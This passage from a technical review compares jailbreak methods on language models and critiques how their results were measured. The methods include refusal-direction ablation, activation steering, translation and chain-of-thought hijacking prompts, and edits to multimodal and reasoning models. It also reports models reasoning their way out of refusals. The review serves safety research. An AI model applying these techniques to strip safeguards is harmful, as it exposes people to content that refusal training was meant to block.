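An edit's location can matter as much as its method. Dang and Ngo edited only the last layer and obtained much lower rates on Meta's newer models. Their standard edit succeeded on 33.6 percent of HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 10.3 percent on Llama 3.2 3B. They found that the refusal direction overlapped with a component shared by the last-layer activations of all text. Removing this overlap raised the rates to 62.6 and 56.7 percent, respectively. On six other models, the correction changed the rate by less than 3 percentage points.

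Four of these papers tested activation edits on Gemma 2 9B. The table lists six of the resulting success rates, which range from 14 to 96 percent. Other edits, such as Curveball, failed completely.

| Edit on Gemma 2 9B | Source | Requests | Judge | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction, last layer only | Dang and Ngo | 240, HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 14 |
| Remove one direction (averages) | Piras and colleagues | 159, HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 39 |
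| Remove one direction (averages) | Chen and colleagues | 200, mixed | HarmBench classifier | 71 |
| Subtract the difference between averages | Abdullaev and colleagues | 100, JailbreakBench | Llama Guard 3 | 76 |
| Adaptive steering | Abdullaev and colleagues | 100, JailbreakBench | Llama Guard 3 | 86 |
| Remove several directions | Piras and colleagues | 159, HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 96 |

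Differences in requests and judges account for some of this range, but the lowest and highest figures in the table come from the same benchmark and classifier. A low success rate for one edit is therefore poor evidence that a model resists edits in general, just as GCG's 5 percent on the same model is poor evidence that it resists prompt-based attacks.

Zhang and Sun compare their attack with prompt-based jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B. Their attack changes two directions, one for harm and one for refusal, and they report a 91.8 percent success rate on HarmBench, compared with 22.6 percent for the single-direction edit. The comparison is less direct because they scored their own attack with Llama Guard 3 but copied the other figures from Arditi and colleagues, who used the HarmBench classifier. They also swapped the rates for GCG and AutoPrompt on Llama 2, so GCG appears to succeed 17.0 percent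 of the time instead of 34.5 percent.

The attack seems strong. On StrongREJECT requests, it raised Llama 2 7B's mean score from 0.015 to 0.750. A judge that merely overlooked refusals would be unlikely to produce that increase. On three other models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 82 to 91 percent of HarmBench requests, compared with 7 to 22 percent for plain requests. It is unclear how much it improves on the older edit without a test that uses the same judge and system prompt for both.

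### Carrying an attack to new requests and new models

An edit calculated from one set of harmful requests also works well on others. Piras and colleagues calculated their directions from one collection of harmful requests and tested them on HarmBench. Zhang and Sun calculated theirs from 100 StrongREJECT requests, and the edit succeeded on up to 97.9 percent of AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B. The success rate on HarmBench was 92 percent with 100 examples and 84 percent with only ten.

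The attacker has to repeat the calculation for each model, because each model develops its own way of representing information during training and the numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning across models. Suppose one model represents refusal along (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier two-dimensional example, and another along (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so removing the first model's direction from the second model would leave the second model's refusal signal unchanged. The edit is general in the sense that the same procedure for finding a direction may work on both models. Chen and colleagues' failures on five of seven models show that the procedure does not always work.

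A prompt is easier to transfer between models because any model that accepts text can process it, but it often becomes less effective. In Arditi and colleagues' comparison, the transferred suffix succeeded on 48.4 percent of requests on Qwen 7B, compared with 73.3 percent for the suffix optimized on that model. The loss on Qwen 14B was similar. On the two larger Llama 2 models, the transferred suffix did better than the suffix optimized on each model, although neither had a success rate above 16 percent. The same collection of human-written templates also transferred unevenly, succeeding on 42.2 percent of requests on Qwen 72B and none on Llama 2 70B.

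Attackers can also try prompts from open models on closed ones, although a prompt that succeeds on an open model may fail on a closed one. Zhang and Sun describe the transfer of optimized prompts to proprietary models as unclear, citing "Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal", a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy. Prompts that people or other models write in ordinary language don't depend on one model's gradients, but they must still get past whatever training and filters the closed product has.

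An attacker who can download the target has reason to prefer the edit on models like Qwen, because it succeeds about 80 percent of the time on every size and takes one calculation per model. Someone with only text access could expect a success rate of 37 to 48 percent on those models from a ready-made suffix, or 52 to 58 percent from PAIR, which has to start again for every request.

### Carrying a direction to other languages

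Ifebi and colleagues report that a 2025 study of 14 languages by Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions calculated from English requests transferred to the other languages with near-perfect effectiveness. Ifebi and colleagues found a limit to this transfer in the 18 languages they studied.

The study measured the distance between harmful and harmless requests along each refusal direction, without removing any direction from the models. Along the main direction, the distance on Qwen2.5 7B was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. The corresponding distances were 6.1 and 3.8 on Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and 2.8 and 0.75 on Llama 3.1 8B. Additional refusal directions separated harmful from harmless requests in English, but in other languages they barely separated them or put them in the wrong order. An edit that removes several directions might therefore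 lose much of its advantage outside English, although the study did not test this.

The search for these directions favored separation in other languages as well as in English, so transfer may look better than it would for a direction calculated from English alone. Even so, the main direction hardly separated the two kinds of request in the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, or in Swahili.

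Translating a harmful request is itself a prompt attack, and it works best in languages with little data. Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if a safety classifier did not label the reply a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate was about 8 percent in the five languages with the most data, including English, and nearly 80 percent in the five with the least. It was 97 percent in Zulu and 100 percent in Yoruba. The model already refuses so few requests in those two languages that removing a refusal direction can add almost nothing to the success rate.

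Those rates probably overstate the harm. A model that misunderstands a Yoruba request and writes something irrelevant has not refused, so its reply counts as a successful attack. This error can be large. The high success rate of Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack almost vanished under a stricter judge. Ifebi and colleagues screened out incoherent replies, but a coherent reply can still fail to answer the question.

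Other changes to the language produce a different pattern. Korean requests written in Latin letters succeeded 98 percent of the time on Aya and 99 percent on Llama, while French requests written in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters never succeeded. Translating only the few words that make a request harmful, and leaving the rest in English, worked moderately well regardless of how much training data the language had, including 82 percent of the time for Yoruba on Llama. An average over "multilingual attacks" would hide these differences, and a single refusal direction calculated from ordinary English requests can't be used to predict them.

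### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, but a diffusion language model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, working on many positions at once. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) adapts directional ablation to three such models and compares it with prompt attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 2 rated unsafe.

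| Attack | LLaDA 8B | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| GCG | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| PAIR | 36 | 21 | 71 |
| Slice | 43 | 37 | 71 |
| Removing one direction | 84 | 81 | 69 |

Slice is a prompt-based attack that also sets the opening words of the reply. On the two LLaDA models, removing one direction produced about twice as many unsafe replies as the best prompt attack. On MMaDA, which answered half the requests without any attack, removing the direction did no better than PAIR or Slice. PAIR could make up to 25 attempts at each request, so too few attempts do not explain its lower success rates on LLaDA.

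GCG probably fails on LLaDA because LLaDA is a diffusion model. GCG adds a suffix meant to make the reply start by agreeing, on the assumption that the rest will follow. A diffusion model can fill in later parts of the reply before or together with the beginning, so the suffix has less control over the outcome. Shnaidman and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to GCG having been developed for next-token prediction.

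The researchers also calculated a working direction from the marker tokens before the request. In an ordinary language model, those tokens contain no information about the request because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A diffusion model attends to the whole input at once, so information about the request reaches the marker tokens too. With this direction, 81, 80 and 75 percent of the three models' replies were unsafe, close to the rates in the table.

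Directions transferred well between English and Chinese, the two languages that make up most of LLaDA's training text. When Shnaidman and colleagues applied a direction from one language, unchanged, to requests in the other, unsafe replies rose from at most 1 percent to 69 percent in one test and 91 percent in the other.

Shnaidman and colleagues moved the direction from LLaDA to Llama 3 8B, where it had no measurable effect. They conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the model's architecture. The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that two models trained separately would probably use different directions even if both generated text one token at a time. A useful control would be to move a direction between two ordinary models that share an architecture but were trained separately. The simpler explanation doesn't apply to models built from the same weights,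 such as multimodal models that developers make by extending a text model.

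## Success rates on reasoning models

An ordinary chat model begins to refuse or comply in the first words of its reply, whereas a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first. The model can use the chain to recognize that a request is harmful, but the chain also gives an attack more text to influence. Activation edits and prompt-based attacks have both reached success rates above 90 percent on reasoning models. Whether the chain offers any protection depends partly on when a refusal forms.

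### Before, during or after the reasoning

A reasoning model's activations may already determine whether it will refuse a request once it has processed the prompt. The outcome may instead depend on what the model writes while reasoning, or change when the reasoning ends and the answer starts. Researchers have found evidence for each possibility, partly because they studied different models.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a refusal can be predicted before the reasoning starts. In four open models, they trained a classifier on the activation at the first token of the reasoning chain to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The text of the first token was far less predictive, so most of the information came from the activation.

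The researchers also cut reasoning chains after the first 20 percent and sampled eight answers from each shortened chain, which usually agreed. Later reasoning often looked like deliberation but had little effect. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answer.

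Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a larger role for the chain of thought. They studied three distilled models, which were trained to imitate the output of a larger reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies. Their main collection contained 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks, and they added 500 borderline requests for this test. For each request, they sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT instructions.

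Answers from the same chain varied less than answers from different chains, which suggests that the chain affects the answer. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all answers to a request and 0.108 within a single chain. On GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.045 across all answers and 0.003 within a chain.

These averages can exaggerate the effect. Suppose five answers are sampled from each of five chains, and 24 score 0 while one scores 1 purely by chance. The standard deviation is then 0.196 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within chains. Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request to the distilled Llama model, all ten answers sampled from each of two chains complied fully, and every answer from the other three chains was a refusal.

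Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning chain, kept progressively more sentences from the start of each chain, and had the model regenerate the rest. On the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, while on GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became clear more gradually. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher.

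These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. Their classifier averaged 76 to 88 percent accuracy on refusals and compliant answers, which leaves a substantial minority of cases where the chain could affect the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests and looked most closely at those where the chain did affect it. Cutting a chain at 20 percent keeps its opening sentence, so that test can't show whether the outcome was fixed before the chain began or by its first words.

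Some models reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked a harm signal and a compliance signal in each sentence of s1.1-7B's reasoning about a harmful request. The model had been further trained on harmless reasoning problems. When it wrote sentences that argued against its own concerns, the harm signal fell and the compliance signal rose.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate from an activation whether a model would refuse. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, including the markers that close the reasoning. Models that did well showed little or no drop. Removing about 3 percent of the attention heads reduced attack success rates in poorly performing models to below 10 percent, which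 suggests that those heads had been suppressing refusal.

The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so its high score during the reasoning may partly reflect the text's harmful subject rather than an upcoming refusal. But removing the heads changed the models' answers, and a probe error could not explain that change.

### Ablation on four reasoning models

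Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested directional ablation on their four models. They calculated each refusal direction by comparing requests or chains that consistently led to refusal with ones that consistently led to compliance, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. They took one version from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations averaged over the whole chain. The two versions generally had low cosine similarity, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal has more than one component.

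The table gives the percentage of 487 held-out requests that each model refused. It also gives the average StrongREJECT score after ablation on 24 of those requests that all four models always refused without ablation.

| Model | Refused, no edit | Refused, chain direction | Refused, prompt direction | Score on 24, chain direction | Score on 24, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
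| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Ablation almost eliminated refusal on every model, including GPT-OSS-20B, which had refused 93.4 percent of requests before ablation. But Yamaguchi and colleagues judged ablation less reliable on these models than on models without reasoning. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how they counted refusals. They counted a request as refused only if its answers had an average score below 0.4. A request averaging 0.45 was therefore not counted as refused, although they describe a score of 0.5 as partial compliance hedged with warnings.

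The 487 requests also included many easy ones. The two DeepSeek models answered 61 and 70 percent of all 487 before the edit, and about a quarter of the full collection came from a benchmark of borderline requests. The 24 requests that every model refused are a harder test, and the average score on them after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. The choice of direction greatly affected results for the distilled Llama model, and no single choice was best for all four models.

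Part of the shortfall on GPT-OSS-20B comes from reasoning chains that never ended. With the prompt direction, 39.9 percent of runs on the 24 requests didn't finish, and some chains repeated themselves endlessly or turned into gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished runs as 0, so the average of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.94 among the runs that finished. An attacker could rerun the failures, so the edit may be more effective than its average score implies, but it clearly disrupts the model's reasoning.

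Ablating the chain direction also reduced ordinary abilities. Each model took three difficult reasoning tests, and scores fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value in ten of the twelve comparisons. One of the tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves its score by more than 3 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues found much smaller losses on most chat models, though largely on tests that need less reasoning. A long chain gives a small disturbance many more chances to cause a mistake, which may explain some of the difference.

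These losses support Yamaguchi and colleagues' view that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models. The evidence that ablation elicits fewer harmful answers is weaker because it relies on a comparison with Arditi and colleagues' results, which came from different models, requests and judges and varied widely between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used some of the held-out requests to choose the best version of each edit, so their figures may be slightly too high.

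### Separating the edit from the chain

An edit applied throughout a reply can affect the answer both directly and by changing the chain of thought it builds on. Yang and colleagues separated these effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 requests it normally refused, and controlled which chain of thought preceded each answer.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Compliance (%) |
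|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 |
| Original | Direction from the end of the request | 39 |
| Original | Direction from the end of the reasoning | 43 |
| None | Direction from the end of the request | 70 |
| Written again under steering | Direction from the end of the request | 94 |
| Written again under steering | None | 48 |

Keeping the original chain of thought isolates the direct effect of steering on the answer. The model wrote that chain without steering and then refused, so steering had to overcome text that already favoured refusal. It did so for 39 to 43 percent of the requests.

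Removing the chain took away that opposing text, and compliance rose to 70 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning had been reinforcing refusal. However, they had selected requests that the model refused when it reasoned, so a run with neither chain nor steering might also have produced some compliance, and they did not include one. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short increased refusal in models with a sharp drop at the end of the chain, so removing the chain probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

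When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, the edit could act by both routes, and compliance reached 94 percent. An attacker who edits activations would normally work this way, having no need to keep the original reasoning. The 94 percent figure should therefore be compared with results from edits on ordinary chat models, while the 39 percent figure is useful mainly for explaining how the edit works.

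Yang and colleagues then switched steering off and gave the model the chain of thought it had written under steering. The model complied with 48 percent of the requests, so the altered chain of thought alone produced about half the effect, and the rest also required steering during the answer.

The two routes seem to reinforce each other. Steering succeeded on 39 requests with the original chain, and the altered chain succeeded on 48 without steering. Combining them succeeded on 94. Even if the first two groups didn't overlap, they would total only 87, so the model complied with at least seven requests only when it had both the altered chain and the steering. That margin is small, given that the judge disagreed with human labels on about one response in seven. The steering rates are also the best among the layers the researchers tried, and they come from a single model.

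*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that reasoning can follow an edit instead of correcting it. The researchers steered reasoning models' decisions about whether to use a software tool, reversing between 7 and 79 percent of them, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought often justified the new decision. The researchers did not test refusal, but the pattern resembles the 94 percent compliance that Yang and colleagues saw when the model rewrote its reasoning.

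Ablation can also be highly effective on a reasoning model that refuses most harmful requests. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed one direction from Qwen3-14B, and the attack success rate on JailbreakBench requests rose from 11 to 91 percent. Adding the direction reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 1 percent. Yamaguchi and colleagues reported a similar result for the smaller Qwen3-8B, which answered about 92 percent of the held-out requests after ablation, but it had already answered 40 percent of them before.

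### Prompt attacks and longer reasoning

Early results suggested that more reasoning would make prompt attacks harder. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned under attack. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic while ignoring a planted instruction, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

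Resistance to harmful requests did not improve as reliably. An automated attacker could often find wording for which answering did not clearly violate policy. More reasoning may help a model apply a rule correctly, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the rule. Zaremba and colleagues note that even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar difference in 12 open reasoning models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by stopping it early or prompting the model to continue. Longer reasoning made the models better at ignoring instructions hidden in documents. QwQ-32B resisted about 35 percent of these attacks with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75 percent with 16,000. Refusal of plain harmful requests barely changed over the same range, staying at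 around 70 percent for Qwen3-8B.

Turning reasoning on or off seems to matter little for refusals in some newer models too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), this changed non-compliance rates by at most 1.5 percentage points in two Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Ri and colleagues found larger changes on harder requests, and the direction varied by model. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often, including when the request was harmless, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often. For 70 to 97 percent of requests, the usual outcome was the same with or without reasoning.

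An attacker can also exploit a model's capacity for long reasoning. The prompt attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* makes the model reason at length about something harmless before it gets to the harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time on four closed models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. It also reached 100 percent on DeepSeek-R1 and three other reasoning models.

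Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded 5 to 69 percent of the time on the same four closed models. Claude 4 Sonnet looked especially resistant to them, with rates between 5 and 22 percent, but the newer attack succeeded 94 percent of the time.

The attack was somewhat less successful on GPT-5-mini. It succeeded on 72 percent of requests at the lowest of the three reasoning settings tested, 76 percent at the next and 68 percent at the highest. With 50 requests at each setting, these differences are well within chance, so they are not evidence that more reasoning protected the model.

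Attacks can also succeed at high rates on smaller open models. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained an attacking model separately against each of five reasoning models. Before they added a defence, the attacks succeeded on nearly 100 percent of requests to each model.

Filters and checks around a model can lower attack success rates. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports near-perfect success for several reasoning-specific attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini without added protection. A layered defence that separated the user's task from untrusted text and checked the model's reasoning kept the success rate of every tested attack at or below 15 percent. Attacks designed to get past this defence might succeed more often.

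### Why length alone doesn't explain success

Longer reasoning left refusal roughly unchanged in Wu and colleagues' tests but seemed to weaken it in tests by Zhao, Fu and colleagues. In their preliminary test on s1-32B, the model complied with 27 percent of 100 harmful requests with almost no reasoning, 51 percent with normal reasoning and 80 percent with extended reasoning. They lengthened the reasoning by changing the prompt, so the wording may have contributed to the increase. The difference between models also matters, because a model trained only on reasoning problems may be more likely to produce reasoning that leads it to comply.

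The content of the chain probably matters at least as much as its length. Wu and colleagues asked models to continue reasoning about the request, while the hijacking attack fills the chain with unrelated, harmless reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested how such reasoning affects activations in Qwen3-14B, using chains of 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the chains grew longer, activations for harmful requests moved less along the refusal direction, but activations for harmless requests changed little.

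A likely cause is that, with longer chains, the model paid less attention to the harmful part of the prompt relative to the harmless part. Disabling a few of the attention heads where this pattern was strongest weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads. The researchers call the process refusal dilution. It resembles a partial ablation that the prompt causes indirectly, though the measurements don't establish that the weaker signal accounts for every successful attack.

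The reasoning chain can also contain harmful information when the model's final answer is a refusal. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, longer chains reduced safety scores on harmful requests by roughly 20 to 40 percent. Anyone running an open model can read the reasoning, but many developers of closed models hide it. Yamaguchi and colleagues judged only final answers, as is common, and success rates calculated this way can miss harmful material that an attacker has already obtained from the reasoning.

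### Whether reasoning protects more against one kind of attack

Reasoning protects against an activation edit mainly when the model wrote its chain of thought without the edit. An attacker who controls the model's computation can apply the edit from the start, and success rates then reach 91 percent on Qwen3-14B and 94 percent on the distilled Llama model. The chain is also vulnerable to prompts, which can influence its contents without editing activations. Neither kind of attack has a consistent advantage in the available results.

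Researchers have tested both attacks on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, so the results can be roughly compared. Shah and colleagues trained an attacking model that succeeded on nearly all requests, with success defined as a StrongREJECT score above 0.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ablation to reduce refusals to between 3.5 and 8.5 percent of held-out requests, but average scores on the 24 hardest were only 0.50 to 0.60. These results slightly favour prompts. However, the prompt attacker learned from repeated attempts against each model, while ablation used the same edit for every request, and the two studies used different requests.

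Baseline refusal rates differ too much between studies to combine their jailbreak success rates into one ranking. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' test, 60 percent in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test, and only about 13 percent in Ri and colleagues' deliberately harder collection.

Reasoning may do more to limit an edit's side effects than to prevent harmful compliance, but the evidence is mixed. *TrustMI* (2026) steered how much Qwen3.5-9B trusted its user and tested it on tool-use tasks. Steering towards trust still increased harmful compliance when the model reasoned first. Steering away from trust lowered scores on harmless tasks by 14.6 percentage points without reasoning and 5.0 with it. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw larger losses, though they used a different edit, ablation, and difficult reasoning tests.

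A proper test would run both jailbreak prompts and activation edits on one model with reasoning on and off, using the same requests, judge and number of tries. If reasoning lowered the success rate of prompts by 20 points and that of edits by 5, it would protect more against prompts on that model. Models such as Qwen3-8B allow this test because the same weights support both modes. Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated chat model can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their safety training may also differ.

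Jailbreaks placed in a model's reasoning need to be tested separately from those placed in its input. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger distilled DeepSeek models were better than smaller ones at resisting jailbreaks in the input, but no better, and sometimes worse, at resisting those in their own reasoning. Shah and colleagues found that activation consistency training, a defence that makes a model's activations for disguised requests match those for plain ones, led models to refuse even when given a compliant chain of thought from an undefended version.

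Yang and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to prompt attacks. Researchers could take the chain of thought a model wrote during a successful attack, place it after the plain request, and let the model answer. If the model usually complied, that would mean the prompt had worked largely by producing a compliant chain, as steering partly did on the distilled Llama model. If the model usually refused, the prompt must also have influenced the answer directly.

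## Success rates on models that take images and audio

Developers often build a multimodal model by attaching an image or speech component to a text model that already refuses harmful requests. The added component gives attackers another kind of input to manipulate and, if they have the weights, more places to edit activations. In most tests so far, editing activations in the text part of the model removes refusals much more reliably than editing them in the parts that process images or sound. Depending on the model, image attacks succeed on anywhere from very few requests to nearly all of them.

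### How an image or a sound reaches the text decoder

The text decoder is the part of a multimodal model that writes the reply, using the same kind of layers as an ordinary chat model. When a user adds a picture, a separate network called an encoder divides it into small patches and computes vectors from them. A projector then converts these into vectors of the same length as those of text tokens. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, write the decoder's input as

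[Z, X]

where Z is the list of image vectors and X is the list of text vectors. The decoder processes both lists together, so its attention can draw on a patch of the picture as well as on a word. Speech takes a similar route through an audio encoder.

Some models instead feed the image vectors into the decoder through extra attention layers, called fusion layers. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) also describes early-fusion models, which use a single tokenizer for text and images.

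Text prompts and image-based attacks change only the model's input, whereas activation edits leave the input unchanged and alter vectors in the encoder, projector, fusion layers or decoder.

### Editing the decoder and editing the parts before it

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, compared these places using one method. At each place, they calculated a difference-in-means direction and removed it. Their edits usually went further than ordinary ablation, reversing an activation's score along the direction instead of setting it to zero. They calculated the direction from harmful and harmless text for the decoder, and from harmful and harmless images or sounds for the other parts.

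The table gives the main results as attack success rates (ASR), in percent. Vision-Instruct is a Llama-based model that accepts images. HADES pairs adversarial images with harmful text, and VLGuard is a set of unsafe requests with images. A speech synthesizer spoke the AdvBench requests.

| Model and requests | Part edited | No edit | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Instruct, HADES | Decoder | 3.4 | 61.6 |
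| Vision-Instruct, HADES | Projector or fusion layers | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, spoken AdvBench | Decoder | 3 | 84 |
| Qwen2-Audio, spoken AdvBench | Projector | 2 | 3 |
| Vision-Instruct, VLGuard | Decoder | 3 | 15 |
| Vision-Instruct, VLGuard | Projector | 3 | 5 |
| Vision-Instruct, VLGuard | Encoder | 3 | 6.5 |

Removing a random direction from the decoder left the HADES rate at 2.4 percent, so general disruption to the model doesn't explain the rise to 61.6 percent. Editing the projector as well as the decoder added little. In a smaller test, the decoder edit alone raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points and the combined edit raised it by 21.

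The high rates come from requests whose harmful content is in the text. When Han and colleagues swapped the HADES images for harmless ones, the decoder edit still worked, and on Qwen2-Audio it also worked when the audio was silent. The edit did not produce a similar gain on FigStep, which prints the harmful request inside the image. On VLGuard, which was meant to check whether the result depended on harmful text, it succeeded on only 15 percent of 200 requests. The edit clearly removes refusals of harmful text paired with an image, but the evidence that it works when the harm is in the image is much weaker.

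The researchers also measured how far each edit moved HADES prompts along the decoder's refusal direction. The decoder edit moved all of them past the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages. After edits to the encoder or projector, 13 to 15 percent were past it, compared with 5 percent without an edit. In a further test, they ranked each direction against 50 random ones by how much it shifted the model from refusing towards complying. The decoder direction ranked above all 50, while the encoder and projector directions ranked near the middle.

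Other results on VLGuard complicate the conclusion that only the decoder matters. The main comparison used a weaker edit at the encoder than at the decoder. When Han and colleagues applied the decoder's multiplier at the encoder, coherent harmful replies rose from 3.5 to 23.2 percent, a larger gain than the decoder edit had produced, although 11.5 percent of replies were gibberish. The original encoder edit, which used the calculated direction, reached only 7.5 percent, compared with 32 percent for random edits of the same size.

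Disturbing the encoder can therefore produce harmful replies, but the calculated direction doesn't seem to be the reason. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar effect from random steering in text models. Some of the 32 percent may also be scoring errors, because the judge was a version of Llama Guard, which labelled nearly all collapsed text harmful in Dang and Ngo's tests.

Han and colleagues limit their claim to this one recipe. The encoder and projector may contain no refusal signal, or they may contain one that a single averaged direction misses. The decoder might also restore refusal after an earlier edit has removed it. The recipe compares texts at one location and images or sounds at the others, so the tests differ in input type as well as location.

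The decoder edit's results were also less convincing on LLaVA-1.5, an older vision model that often complied without any edit. The edit raised the attack success rate on 176 requests from 27 to 44 percent, but a random edit raised it to 30 percent.

### Refusal of spoken requests

A second study supports the finding about the decoder for speech. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested five audio models on 588 harmful spoken requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. They measured a refusal margin, which is positive when the model favours first words typical of a refusal over those typical of an answer.

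On Qwen2.5-Omni, removing one direction at a single decoder layer lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to slightly below zero. Removing a direction at the projector lowered it by only 0.013. Blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7, so the model was using the sound.

A direction calculated from written requests had 99 percent of the effect of one calculated from spoken requests. In the opposite test, the direction from speech had 73 percent of the effect of the direction from text. The model therefore seems to refuse spoken requests largely through what it learned from text. Foo and Lee note that their recordings were word-for-word readings, so the model may be converting speech into something like a transcript and then refusing the transcript.

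The size of the effect depended on the harmless requests used for comparison. The original harmless requests followed templates, unlike the harmful ones. With naturally worded harmless requests, the drop in the margin shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which was still far larger than the drop at an early decoder layer.

A lower margin didn't always lead to harmful answers. The edit turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49 percent of Voxtral's, 24 percent of Audio Flamingo 3's, 10 percent of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's. The edit lowered Ultravox's margin by 7.7 from 13.1 and DeSTA's by 6.0 from 8.2, so both models would still favour refusal. These figures come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only approximate. Foo and Lee also edited one layer at a time, whereas Arditi and colleagues' ablation covers every layer and would probably remove more refusals.

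Han and colleagues likewise found ordinary ablation weak on DeSTA. They got better results there with a variant that replaces each activation's score along the direction with the average score for harmless requests. A low rate on DeSTA may therefore reflect the choice of edit more than the strength of the model's safety training.

Attackers can also change how a request sounds. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), neutral speech scored +0.42 along Qwen2-Audio's refusal direction, while panicked speech scored −0.31 and fast speech −0.18. The paper calls this analysis exploratory and doesn't establish that the lower scores caused compliance. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that steering three open audio models to refuse fewer harmless requests could also make them refuse fewer harmful ones.

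### Carrying a direction from a text model to models built from it

A direction calculated on one model usually has no effect on a separately trained one, but a multimodal model is often built with a text model's decoder. Han and colleagues tested whether the text model's direction still works after multimodal training and other kinds of further training. They applied each direction unchanged, which is possible only when both models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

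They first measured how much the borrowed direction overlapped with the target model's own refusal directions from seven layers. An overlap of 1 means the target's directions can be combined to form the borrowed one exactly, and 0 means it is at right angles to all of them. Random directions almost always had an overlap below about 0.07. The last column shows the borrowed direction's gain as a share of the gain from the target's own direction. If a model's own direction raised ASR by 80 points and the borrowed one by 40, this share would be 50 percent.

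| Source of the direction | Target model | Overlap | Share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical, a medical model | 0.82 | 84 |
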